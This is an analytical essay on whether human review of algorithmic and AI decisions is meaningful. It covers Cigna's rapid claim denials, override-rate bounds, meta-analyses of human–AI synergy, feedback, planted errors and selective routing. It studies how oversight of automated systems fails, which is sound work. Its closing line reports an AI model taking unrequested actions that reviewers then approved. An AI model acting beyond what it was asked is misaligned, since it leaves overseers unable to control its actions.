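In the first objection, Green treats human review mainly as a way to improve decisions. People may also want a human to hear them because they think it disrespectful for a machine to decide something important about them. Green cites studies in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. On this view, a hearing has some value even if it doesn't make the decision more accurate. But the argument supports human review only if the reviewer pays attention. A patient whose insurer's doctor approves her denial without opening her file has hardly been treated with more respect than one denied by software.

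Reviewing appeals is more likely to improve accuracy than routine checks, because people seldom appeal decisions they believe were right. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time overall but only 60% of the time in the cases people appeal. Under the break-even rule, a reviewer's catch rate would have to be more than 19 times her false override rate if she checked every case, but only more than 1.5 times if she checked just the appeals. The person appealing can also point to the mistake. In February 2025 the CJEU made this easier by ruling, in another credit-scoring case, that people are entitled to an explanation of how an automated system used their data to reach its result.

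Appeals don't help the many people who never make one. Green notes that people may not know how to appeal, may lack the means, or may suffer the harm before anyone answers. A check that happens automatically does not depend on the person's energy or education.

People also know relevant facts that a system lacks. Green replies that an agency should redesign or stop using an algorithm that ignores something important. That works for a fact that comes up often, such as a disability, but no designer can list everything that might matter. If a claimant missed an appointment because her street had flooded, it is easier to let an official excuse her than to program the software to account for floods.

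A named official can explain a decision and answer for it, provided she had real control over it. Green's proposal is compatible with this, because an agency can answer for choosing the system while an official answers for how she handled a particular appeal.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on how Cigna, a large American health insurer, reviewed some claims. Cigna's software, PXDX, compared the test or procedure on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the combination was not on Cigna's approved list, the software passed the claim to a company doctor to deny.

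ProPublica calculated from internal records that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month, which would have left her less than ten seconds for each even if she had done nothing else for 160 hours. A former Cigna doctor said he could submit 50 denials in about ten seconds without opening the patients' files.

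Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PXDX speeds up payment for common, relatively inexpensive tests and does not use AI. It also said the reviews take place after treatment, so they do not stop anyone from getting care. These are fair points about the system's purpose, and a rule that matches codes may be right most of the time. But a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill, and a doctor cannot judge in a second whether an unusual test was necessary. ProPublica also found a document in which the company estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial.

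Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. Suzanne Kisting-Leung, the first named plaintiff, said the company had refused to pay for ultrasounds her doctor ordered to check for a suspected risk of ovarian cancer. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims but allowed others to continue. One issue was whether Cigna had broken the terms of health plans that promised a decision by a medical director. The judge ruled only on whether the complaint was legally sufficient, not on whether its allegations were true.

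California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, forbids health insurers to let "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software" deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may make that decision, after considering the patient's medical history, individual circumstances and own doctor's recommendation. Insurers must also let regulators inspect the software.

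SB 1120 covers reviews after treatment and applies to any software, so neither of Cigna's main replies would exempt a system like PXDX. If the 1.2-second average is accurate, it is hard to see how reviewers could have considered each patient's history. But the law sets no minimum time and does not require insurers to publish how long reviews take, so outsiders may not learn of a violation unless someone leaks the records, as happened with Cigna. The law also generally does not apply to plans in which employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves, because federal law exempts those plans from state insurance rules. More than half of American workers with employer coverage are in such plans.

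### What an override rate can reveal

A very low override rate can also expose nominal review. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that advisers in Poland's employment offices changed the algorithm's category for a job seeker in 0.58% of cases. Reviewers can correct an error only by changing a result, so the share they change limits their catch rate. If *o* is the override rate and *a* is the system's accuracy, the catch rate *c* satisfies

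*c* ≤ *o*/(1 − *a*)

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the Polish results were wrong, although it is hard to define a "wrong" category of support. Of every 10,000 results, 1,000 would have been wrong and advisers would have changed 58. Even if every change corrected an error, advisers would have caught only 5.8% of the errors.

| Assumed share of results that were wrong | Highest possible catch rate |
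| --- | --- |
| 1% | 58% |
| 2% | 29% |
| 5% | 11.6% |
| 10% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 2.9% |

VioGén is a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The EDPS cites an external audit that found police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. If 10% of the recommendations were wrong, the officers could have corrected at most half of them.

The override rate alone doesn't show how good a review is. Good reviewers would rarely overrule a system that was nearly always right, and doctors' responses to drug alerts show that a high override rate can accompany poor review. Some European and British guidance that Green surveyed suggests treating decisions as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. A manager might respond by setting a quota for overrides. If a yes/no system gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and reviewers meet a 5% quota by changing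 50 answers at random, they will on average correct five errors and make 45 correct answers wrong.

An auditor can learn much more by having independent experts decide a sample of cases again. Suppose staff change 58 of 10,000 results, and the experts find that 40 of the changes corrected an error and 18 made a correct result wrong. The experts also check 500 randomly chosen unchanged results and find 45 errors. At that rate, staff missed about 895 errors among the 9,942 unchanged results, so their catch rate is 40 out of 935, or about 4%. Their false override rate is only about 0.2%. This review would do slightly more good than harm, but it would not be a strong safeguard.

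Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament should have set the rules on the data used for profiling, and the government ended the scheme the following year. The ruling came from a challenge to the whole system and had little to do with the advisers' thousands of individual reviews.

### The power to change a prediction

Human review can do harm, even when the reviewers are sincere, if it makes people more willing to use a system without making it more accurate. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this with 292 participants in Switzerland, most of them students. Participants predicted how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test, using profiles that included facts such as each student's favourite subject and family background. They earned more for accurate predictions.

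Before each set of five profiles, participants chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers selected the estimates so that the two sources differed by at most two percentile points, and told participants that both were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the estimates unchanged, while the other could adjust them.

| | Could not adjust | Could adjust |
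| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 108 | 184 |
| Chose the model over a person | 66% | About 73% |
| Average error, in percentile points | 17.4 | 18.0 |
| Confidence in their predictions, out of 100 | 41 | 48 |

People who could adjust the estimates were more willing to choose the model and more confident in their predictions, but those predictions were slightly worse. They changed 63% of the estimates, so they were not rubber-stamping them. They changed estimates with large errors slightly less often than those with small errors (60% against 64%), and by smaller amounts.

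The loss of accuracy was small, at 0.6 points on an average error of about 17, and only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The failure to correct large errors is also less damning than it sounds, because these errors probably often occurred when a student had done far better or worse than anyone would guess from the profile. Participants had only that profile, which gave them no information the model lacked. They were not experts and never learned the correct answers during the experiment. An official who can phone the applicant for more information might do better.

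The experiment still gives lawmakers reason to treat public support for human review, or greater confidence in a system that has it, as poor evidence that the review improves decisions. When participants were asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, their average answer was 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

### Testing whether review is meaningful

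Recent rules and guidance have made "meaningful" review more specific. In 2025, California's privacy agency adopted regulations that set three conditions for human involvement in significant automated decisions. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, must analyse it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using such systems have until January 2027 to comply with the main requirements. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement, and organisations assessing this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

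The EDPS guidance of September 2025 goes further by defining meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. The Swiss participants could see the profile and had full authority to change the answer, so they could have met California's conditions if they had understood the model's estimates. They would have failed the EDPS test because their changes made the predictions less accurate.

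An organisation can measure some of these conditions much more easily than others.

| What the reviewer needs | What an auditor could measure |
| --- | --- |
| Enough time | Time spent on each case, and cases per shift |
| Access to other information | How often she opens the file before deciding |
| Understanding of the system | Her answers on practice cases with known errors |
| Authority to disagree | Override rates, and what happened to staff who overrode the system |
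| Independent judgement | How often she abandons an answer she recorded before seeing the system's |
| Ability to improve decisions | Catch and false override rates, from planted errors or a second review |
| Good intentions | Little directly, though targets and bonuses give clues |

Time spent is the easiest of these to check. A very short time can rule out serious review, as it seems to in Cigna's case, but a longer one doesn't show that the review was good, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. A reviewer's targets may reveal more about her intentions than an interview would. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated demands for repayment, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. The EDPS reports that many processed them without a proper review, partly because their targets rewarded the number of notices they issued.

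Planted errors measure the catch rate most directly. Some airports already use Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends similar checks for people who oversee automated decisions. An insurer could insert a claim that its own rules clearly require it to pay. Planted errors would be less useful in child protection, where nobody can be sure which families needed a visit. An agency could plant a wrong date of birth or leave out a police report, but catching these errors would show only that a worker reads the file.

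## When human review helps: the pooled experiments

An organisation that cannot test its own reviewers can look at experiments done elsewhere. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They kept only experiments that measured how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. Many studies leave out how well the AI did alone, so readers cannot tell whether adding a person helped.

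The experiments came from 74 papers and produced 370 results, because many tested several designs or measured performance in several ways. Participants included doctors, students and online workers. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's advice and then made the final decision, as a bail judge does with a risk score.

### The average loss

Vaccaro and colleagues measured human–AI synergy by comparing each human–AI combination with the better of the person or the AI working alone. On average, the combination did worse, with an effect size (Hedges' *g*) of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

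Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average. This puts accuracy, error and quality ratings on a single scale. Suppose the better of the person and the AI averages 80 points alone, and the standard deviation is 10 points. A *g* of −0.23 then means that the two together average 77.7 points. Researchers conventionally call an effect of this size small.

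The combinations did beat people working alone, with a *g* of 0.64. In the same example, people alone would score about 71, and the AI would raise their score by more than six points, but not to 80. A study that compares doctors with and without AI can therefore show a large benefit even if the AI would have done better by itself. That comparison suits a hospital that must leave the decision to a doctor, but a hospital deciding whether its AI needs a reviewer has to compare the reviewed AI with the AI alone.

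The figure of −0.23 may slightly overstate the loss. When a person and an AI are about equally good, the one that scores higher in an experiment does so partly by luck, and the combination has to beat that lucky score. Publication bias is a less likely explanation, because journals would probably prefer experiments in which the combination succeeded.

The results also differed greatly between experiments, and almost all of these differences were too large to be due to chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular system, and it is more useful to know which experiments showed gains.

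### Who does better alone

When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination did better than either (*g* = 0.46). When the AI alone did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues, who kept the screen layout, participant pool and AI accuracy the same across different tasks.

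| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors to raise accuracy on the birds from 73% to 90%, even if they never overrode a correct answer. On the hotel reviews, they must have overridden at least 5% of the AI's correct answers, and more if they corrected any of its errors.

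Both tasks left room for people and the AI to do better together than either did alone. If they made their mistakes independently, at least one of them was right on 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. But participants had to know when to believe the AI and when to believe themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. Participants got 55% of the hotel reviews right, barely better than a coin toss, so they had little basis for overruling the AI.

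In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* illustrates the same problem with an imaginary hospital whose AI is right 90% of the time and whose doctors are right 80% of the time. If each case needs a yes or a no and their mistakes are independent, the AI and a doctor will disagree in 26 of every 100 cases, and the AI will be right in 18 of those. A doctor who always overrides the AI when they disagree lowers accuracy from 90% to 80%. She raises accuracy only if most of her overrides are correct, but she may feel just as sure in the 18 cases where she is wrong as in the eight where she is right.

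A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still help, because the break-even rule depends on which outputs she changes. But these results mean that being a qualified professional is weak evidence that her changes help. The pattern comes from comparing different experiments, though, and those in which people beat the AI may have differed in other ways.

### Deciding and creating

The effect also depended on the kind of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, combining them with AI reduced performance (*g* = −0.27). When they produced something open-ended, such as text or a picture, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.19), but there were only 34 such results and the 95% interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on open-ended tasks was not.

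Vaccaro and colleagues think creative tasks divide more naturally between a person and an AI. Someone writing a report can decide what it should argue and let the AI fill in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Reviewing a loan refusal or a diagnosis usually works the same way, so the less favourable figure from the decision experiments is the relevant one for most human oversight.

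Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average, although designers have put a lot of work into both.

### What newer models may change

Most of the systems in these experiments were older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers, rather than chatbots. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect, which hints that the losses might be fading.

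A newer analysis does not support this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments with generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, using an almost entirely different set of studies. As of 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 results, from 54 experiments, included a score for the AI alone. The average synergy was again negative (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without eight unusual experiments, it was −0.20. The combinations still beat people alone, by about as much as before.

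AI agents did nearly all the searching, selecting and data extraction for this update. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an AI from a different company checked another 30. This second AI agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading, and disagreed with the rest because it could not open some papers. It found no wrong numbers among the extracted results. The checks were small, as the researchers acknowledge, so the exact figure could change, but the overall finding agrees with other work. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that clinicians with a language model did not always outperform the model alone.

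Stronger models will probably make review harder to justify on accuracy. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, more cases will fall into the group where the average loss was largest, and the remaining errors will be rarer and perhaps harder to see. Published experiments also lag behind the models in use, so for a task at which current models clearly beat the reviewers, the −0.54 from the first analysis may be a better guide than the overall average. But a better model could also help reviewers, for example by showing them which of its answers to doubt.

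Vaccaro and colleagues do not conclude that people should stop working with AI. They point out that rare errors can be extremely harmful in fields such as radiology, and that a reviewer who prevents them may be worth having even if she lowers average accuracy. Few of the pooled experiments weighted errors by the harm they cause, so the results mostly don't show whether such a reviewer is worth having.

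### Telling reviewers the right answer

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers in the first analysis and found that only ten gave participants outcome feedback. The typical experiment lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice. Participants in such an experiment have to decide how far to trust an unfamiliar system without finding out whether it was right.

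Berger and colleagues then compared synergy in experiments with and without feedback.

| Experiments | Results | Average synergy (*g*) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI gave explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI gave explanations, with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

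Explanations were associated with a clear loss when people got no feedback. When people did get feedback, the estimate was positive, but its interval includes zero, so the data do not establish a gain. There is stronger evidence that the results with and without feedback differ (0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94). When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

A plausible explanation is that seeing the correct answers teaches people which of the AI's reasons to ignore. Suppose an AI calls a hotel review fake and highlights the word "luxury". A person who never learns the answer may accept that reason every time because it sounds reasonable. If she sees the answers, she may notice after a dozen reviews that genuine guests write "luxury" too, and start ignoring that reason.

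But no study in the collection varied feedback experimentally. Researchers who chose to give feedback may also have chosen easier tasks or recruited keener participants, and either could have produced the difference. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time adjusting for one other feature of the studies, and the effects kept the same direction, but they could adjust only for features that had been recorded. The 24 results with both explanations and feedback also come from very few research teams. Berger and colleagues call their results correlational and ask for experiments that assign feedback at random, which would not be hard to run.

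The more serious limit is practical, because feedback must be accurate and prompt to teach reviewers anything, and some reviewers can't get such feedback. A chatbot's user can check a sum at once, but a bail judge never learns how a defendant she detained would have behaved, and a radiologist may wait two years to learn that she missed a cancer. An employer could train reviewers on old cases with known outcomes, but these may differ from the new ones.

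Feedback may also teach reviewers to defer. In three studies with detailed records, Berger and colleagues found that participants came to agree more with a better-performing AI over time when they had useful signals to learn from. This raises their scores towards the AI's. But a reviewer who learns only to follow the AI will never outperform it or catch its next mistake, because that requires learning where it fails.

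Nobody has good pooled evidence on how well human review of AI decisions works over a reviewer's career. According to the supplement to Berger and colleagues, all 370 results came from laboratory or online experiments rather than routine work.

### Knowing something the system does not

A reviewer who knows a decisive fact can improve on a system much more accurate than she is. Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and the reviewer would get 700 right by herself. In 40 of the cases, she knows something the AI was never given that settles the answer, such as that the patient stopped taking a drug last week. The AI is wrong in 20 of those 40. If she overrides it in those 20 cases and leaves everything else alone, accuracy rises from 90% to 92%.

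The best field evidence that human review can help comes from the Colorado trial, in which child protection workers discussed a new allegation that the risk score had not used. According to a simulation, they did better than the score would have done alone.

People can improve on an AI's decisions even without extra facts if their mistakes differ from the AI's. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development pooled diagnoses from doctors and AI models and found that mixed groups were the most accurate. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, doctors could often make up for the AI's failures, and the AI for theirs. The study used written cases rather than real patients. It also combined separate opinions, which is easier than having one doctor read the AI's opinion and decide whether it is wrong.

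Extra information can also mislead reviewers, as it did when the weaker bail judges gave weight to a missing telephone number. A hospital or court that relies on its reviewers' private knowledge should be able to say which facts it expects them to use and why those facts matter.

### Errors too rare to find

Reviewers also have to stay alert, which is difficult if they hardly ever find anything wrong. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested this by having people search for a target among other objects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This low-prevalence effect occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers as well as students, and the professionals' targets are often even rarer. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical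 image perception*, only three or four in every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer.

When someone checks an AI's output, the targets they are looking for are its errors. If Wolfe's figures carried over, a reviewer would catch 93% of the errors of a system that was wrong half the time, but only 70% of the errors of one that was wrong 1% of the time. The better system would still be much safer, because in 1,000 outputs the reviewer would miss three of its errors, compared with 35 of the worse system's. The low-prevalence effect is therefore no reason to prefer a worse AI, though it suggests that reviewers will catch a smaller share of a better one's errors.

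Wolfe's participants looked for objects in pictures, which takes a different skill from judging whether a diagnosis makes sense. Part of the effect is a change in caution. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people looking for rare targets found fewer of them but also raised fewer false alarms. A reviewer of a very accurate system may likewise make fewer needless overrides, which would partly offset her lower catch rate. Other misses may be lapses of attention, and *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* attributes most misses to such lapses.

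Most of the obvious remedies for missed rare targets have failed. Wolfe's group tried seven, including making people wait before answering and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one increased the detection of rare targets. For that one, the researchers inserted short bursts of trials with frequent targets and told participants afterwards whether they had been right. This also produced more false alarms.

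Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread the extra targets through the task instead. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. In one version, 25 of 250 pictures contained a T. In another, the researchers mixed in 50 more pictures that all contained a T, and showed participants where it was after they answered. People found more of the original 25 targets in this version, with hardly any false alarms. Presenting the extra targets in bursts worked about equally well.

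Planted targets helped only if they resembled the real ones. When participants had to look for both a T and an O, planting more of one letter mostly helped them find that letter. Eye tracking showed that their eyes went more readily to shapes like the ones they had been finding, but that they did not examine more of the picture. Further tests suggested that people improved because the targets seemed more common, rather than because of the feedback itself.

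A company that plants obvious spelling mistakes in an AI's reports should expect its staff to get better at finding spelling mistakes. If it worries about invented citations, it needs to plant those, but it cannot plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of.

Planting enough errors takes work too. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, the extra pictures raised the share containing a target from one in ten to one in four. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs. To make one output in ten wrong, an employer would have to add about 89 planted errors, which would give reviewers 9% more work. Making one in four wrong would require about 307.

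Airport security is the largest example. Managers there use Threat Image Projection, which shows screeners images of fictional weapons, mainly to train them and monitor their performance. American screeners who fall below a monthly standard must take remedial training. Becker and colleagues think the images may also help screeners find real weapons, but their own experiments involved students looking for letters. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each mammogram. Test images could still be worth trying in clinics with only one reader.

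### Making corrections easy

Attentive reviewers may still let an error through if correcting it is tedious. Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested this with a common office task in *Bias in the Loop* (2025). They gave 2,784 participants tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions, along with figures that an AI had supposedly extracted. Participants either accepted each figure or flagged it as wrong. Half also had to type in the correct value for each figure they flagged.

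The published version of *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that people who had to type a correction made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Typing a number takes only a few seconds, so having to write a paragraph to justify each override might deter reviewers much more. A company could have one person flag errors with a click and another correct them. But making overrides effortless could also lead to more needless ones, since hospital drug alerts show how readily people click when nothing more is required.

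Paying a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. Neither did whether the researchers made the first three figures all correct or all wrong, so early errors alone did not make people more careful for the rest of the task. Becker and colleagues' planted targets appeared throughout the task, which may be one reason they worked better.

The strongest predictor of performance was people's existing attitude to AI. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall than people who liked automation. Recruiting sceptics as reviewers might not bring the same benefit, because the researchers could not assign attitudes at random and sceptics may have differed in other ways. Each person also checked only ten tables. Sceptics' suspicion could wear off, or lead to more needless overrides, over thousands of outputs from a system that is nearly always right.

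### Sending only doubtful cases to people

A reviewer can do more good if she sees mainly the cases the system is likely to get wrong. In selective routing, the system handles the clear cases by itself and passes the doubtful ones to a person. The MASAI trial used a milder version, in which one radiologist read every mammogram and a second read only the riskiest.

Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases, of which 800 are easy and 200 are hard. It is right in 98% of the easy cases and 70% of the hard ones, so it gets 784 + 140 = 924 right. A reviewer catches half of its errors and spoils 2% of its correct outputs. If she reviews everything, she corrects 38 errors and spoils about 18 correct outputs, which leaves about 944 right. If she reviews only the hard cases, she corrects 30 errors and spoils about three correct outputs, which leaves about 951 right with a fifth of the work. Reviewing the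 easy cases lowers the total because she corrects eight errors there and makes about 16 new ones.

| Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Right after reviewing all 1,000 | Right after reviewing only the 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1% | 953 | 953 |
| 50% | 2% | 944 | 951 |
| 50% | 5% | 916 | 947 |
| 80% | 1% | 976 | 971 |

The third reviewer would help if they checked only the hard cases, but checking everything would do harm. The last reviewer is good enough to check everything if the organisation can afford it. An organisation might also want the easy cases reviewed if errors are especially dangerous. For the reviewer who spoils 2%, reviewing the easy cases too reduces total harm if a missed error is more than about twice as bad as a spoiled correct output.

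These figures assume that she performs equally well on both kinds of case. She might do better on the hard ones, because nearly a third of them contain an error, which may keep her alert. But if she struggles with the same cases as the AI, as the sepsis doctors did, her catch rate will fall.

The benefit of review also depends on how well the system identifies doubtful cases. If it picked 200 cases at random, the same reviewer would raise the total only from 924 to 928. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the data company Scale AI, tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient had developed kidney damage after a scan. GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To reach a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its answers and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. A buyer who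 compared only accuracy would have missed that GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review.

Those shares depend on a model of how reviewers behave, so a hospital would still have to test its own staff. It would also have to test them on its own patients, because a system may give wrong answers with high confidence on unfamiliar kinds of cases.

Experiments on dividing work between people and AI are promising but few. Only three of the 106 experiments in the first meta-analysis assigned parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of the work (*p* = 0.031). They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat this result as an idea for future experiments. Splitting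 up a task is also different from sending whole cases to a person.

Routing does not guarantee that the person will act on what she receives. In Yan's experiment, people approved nearly half of the unrequested actions that an AI model had flagged for them.
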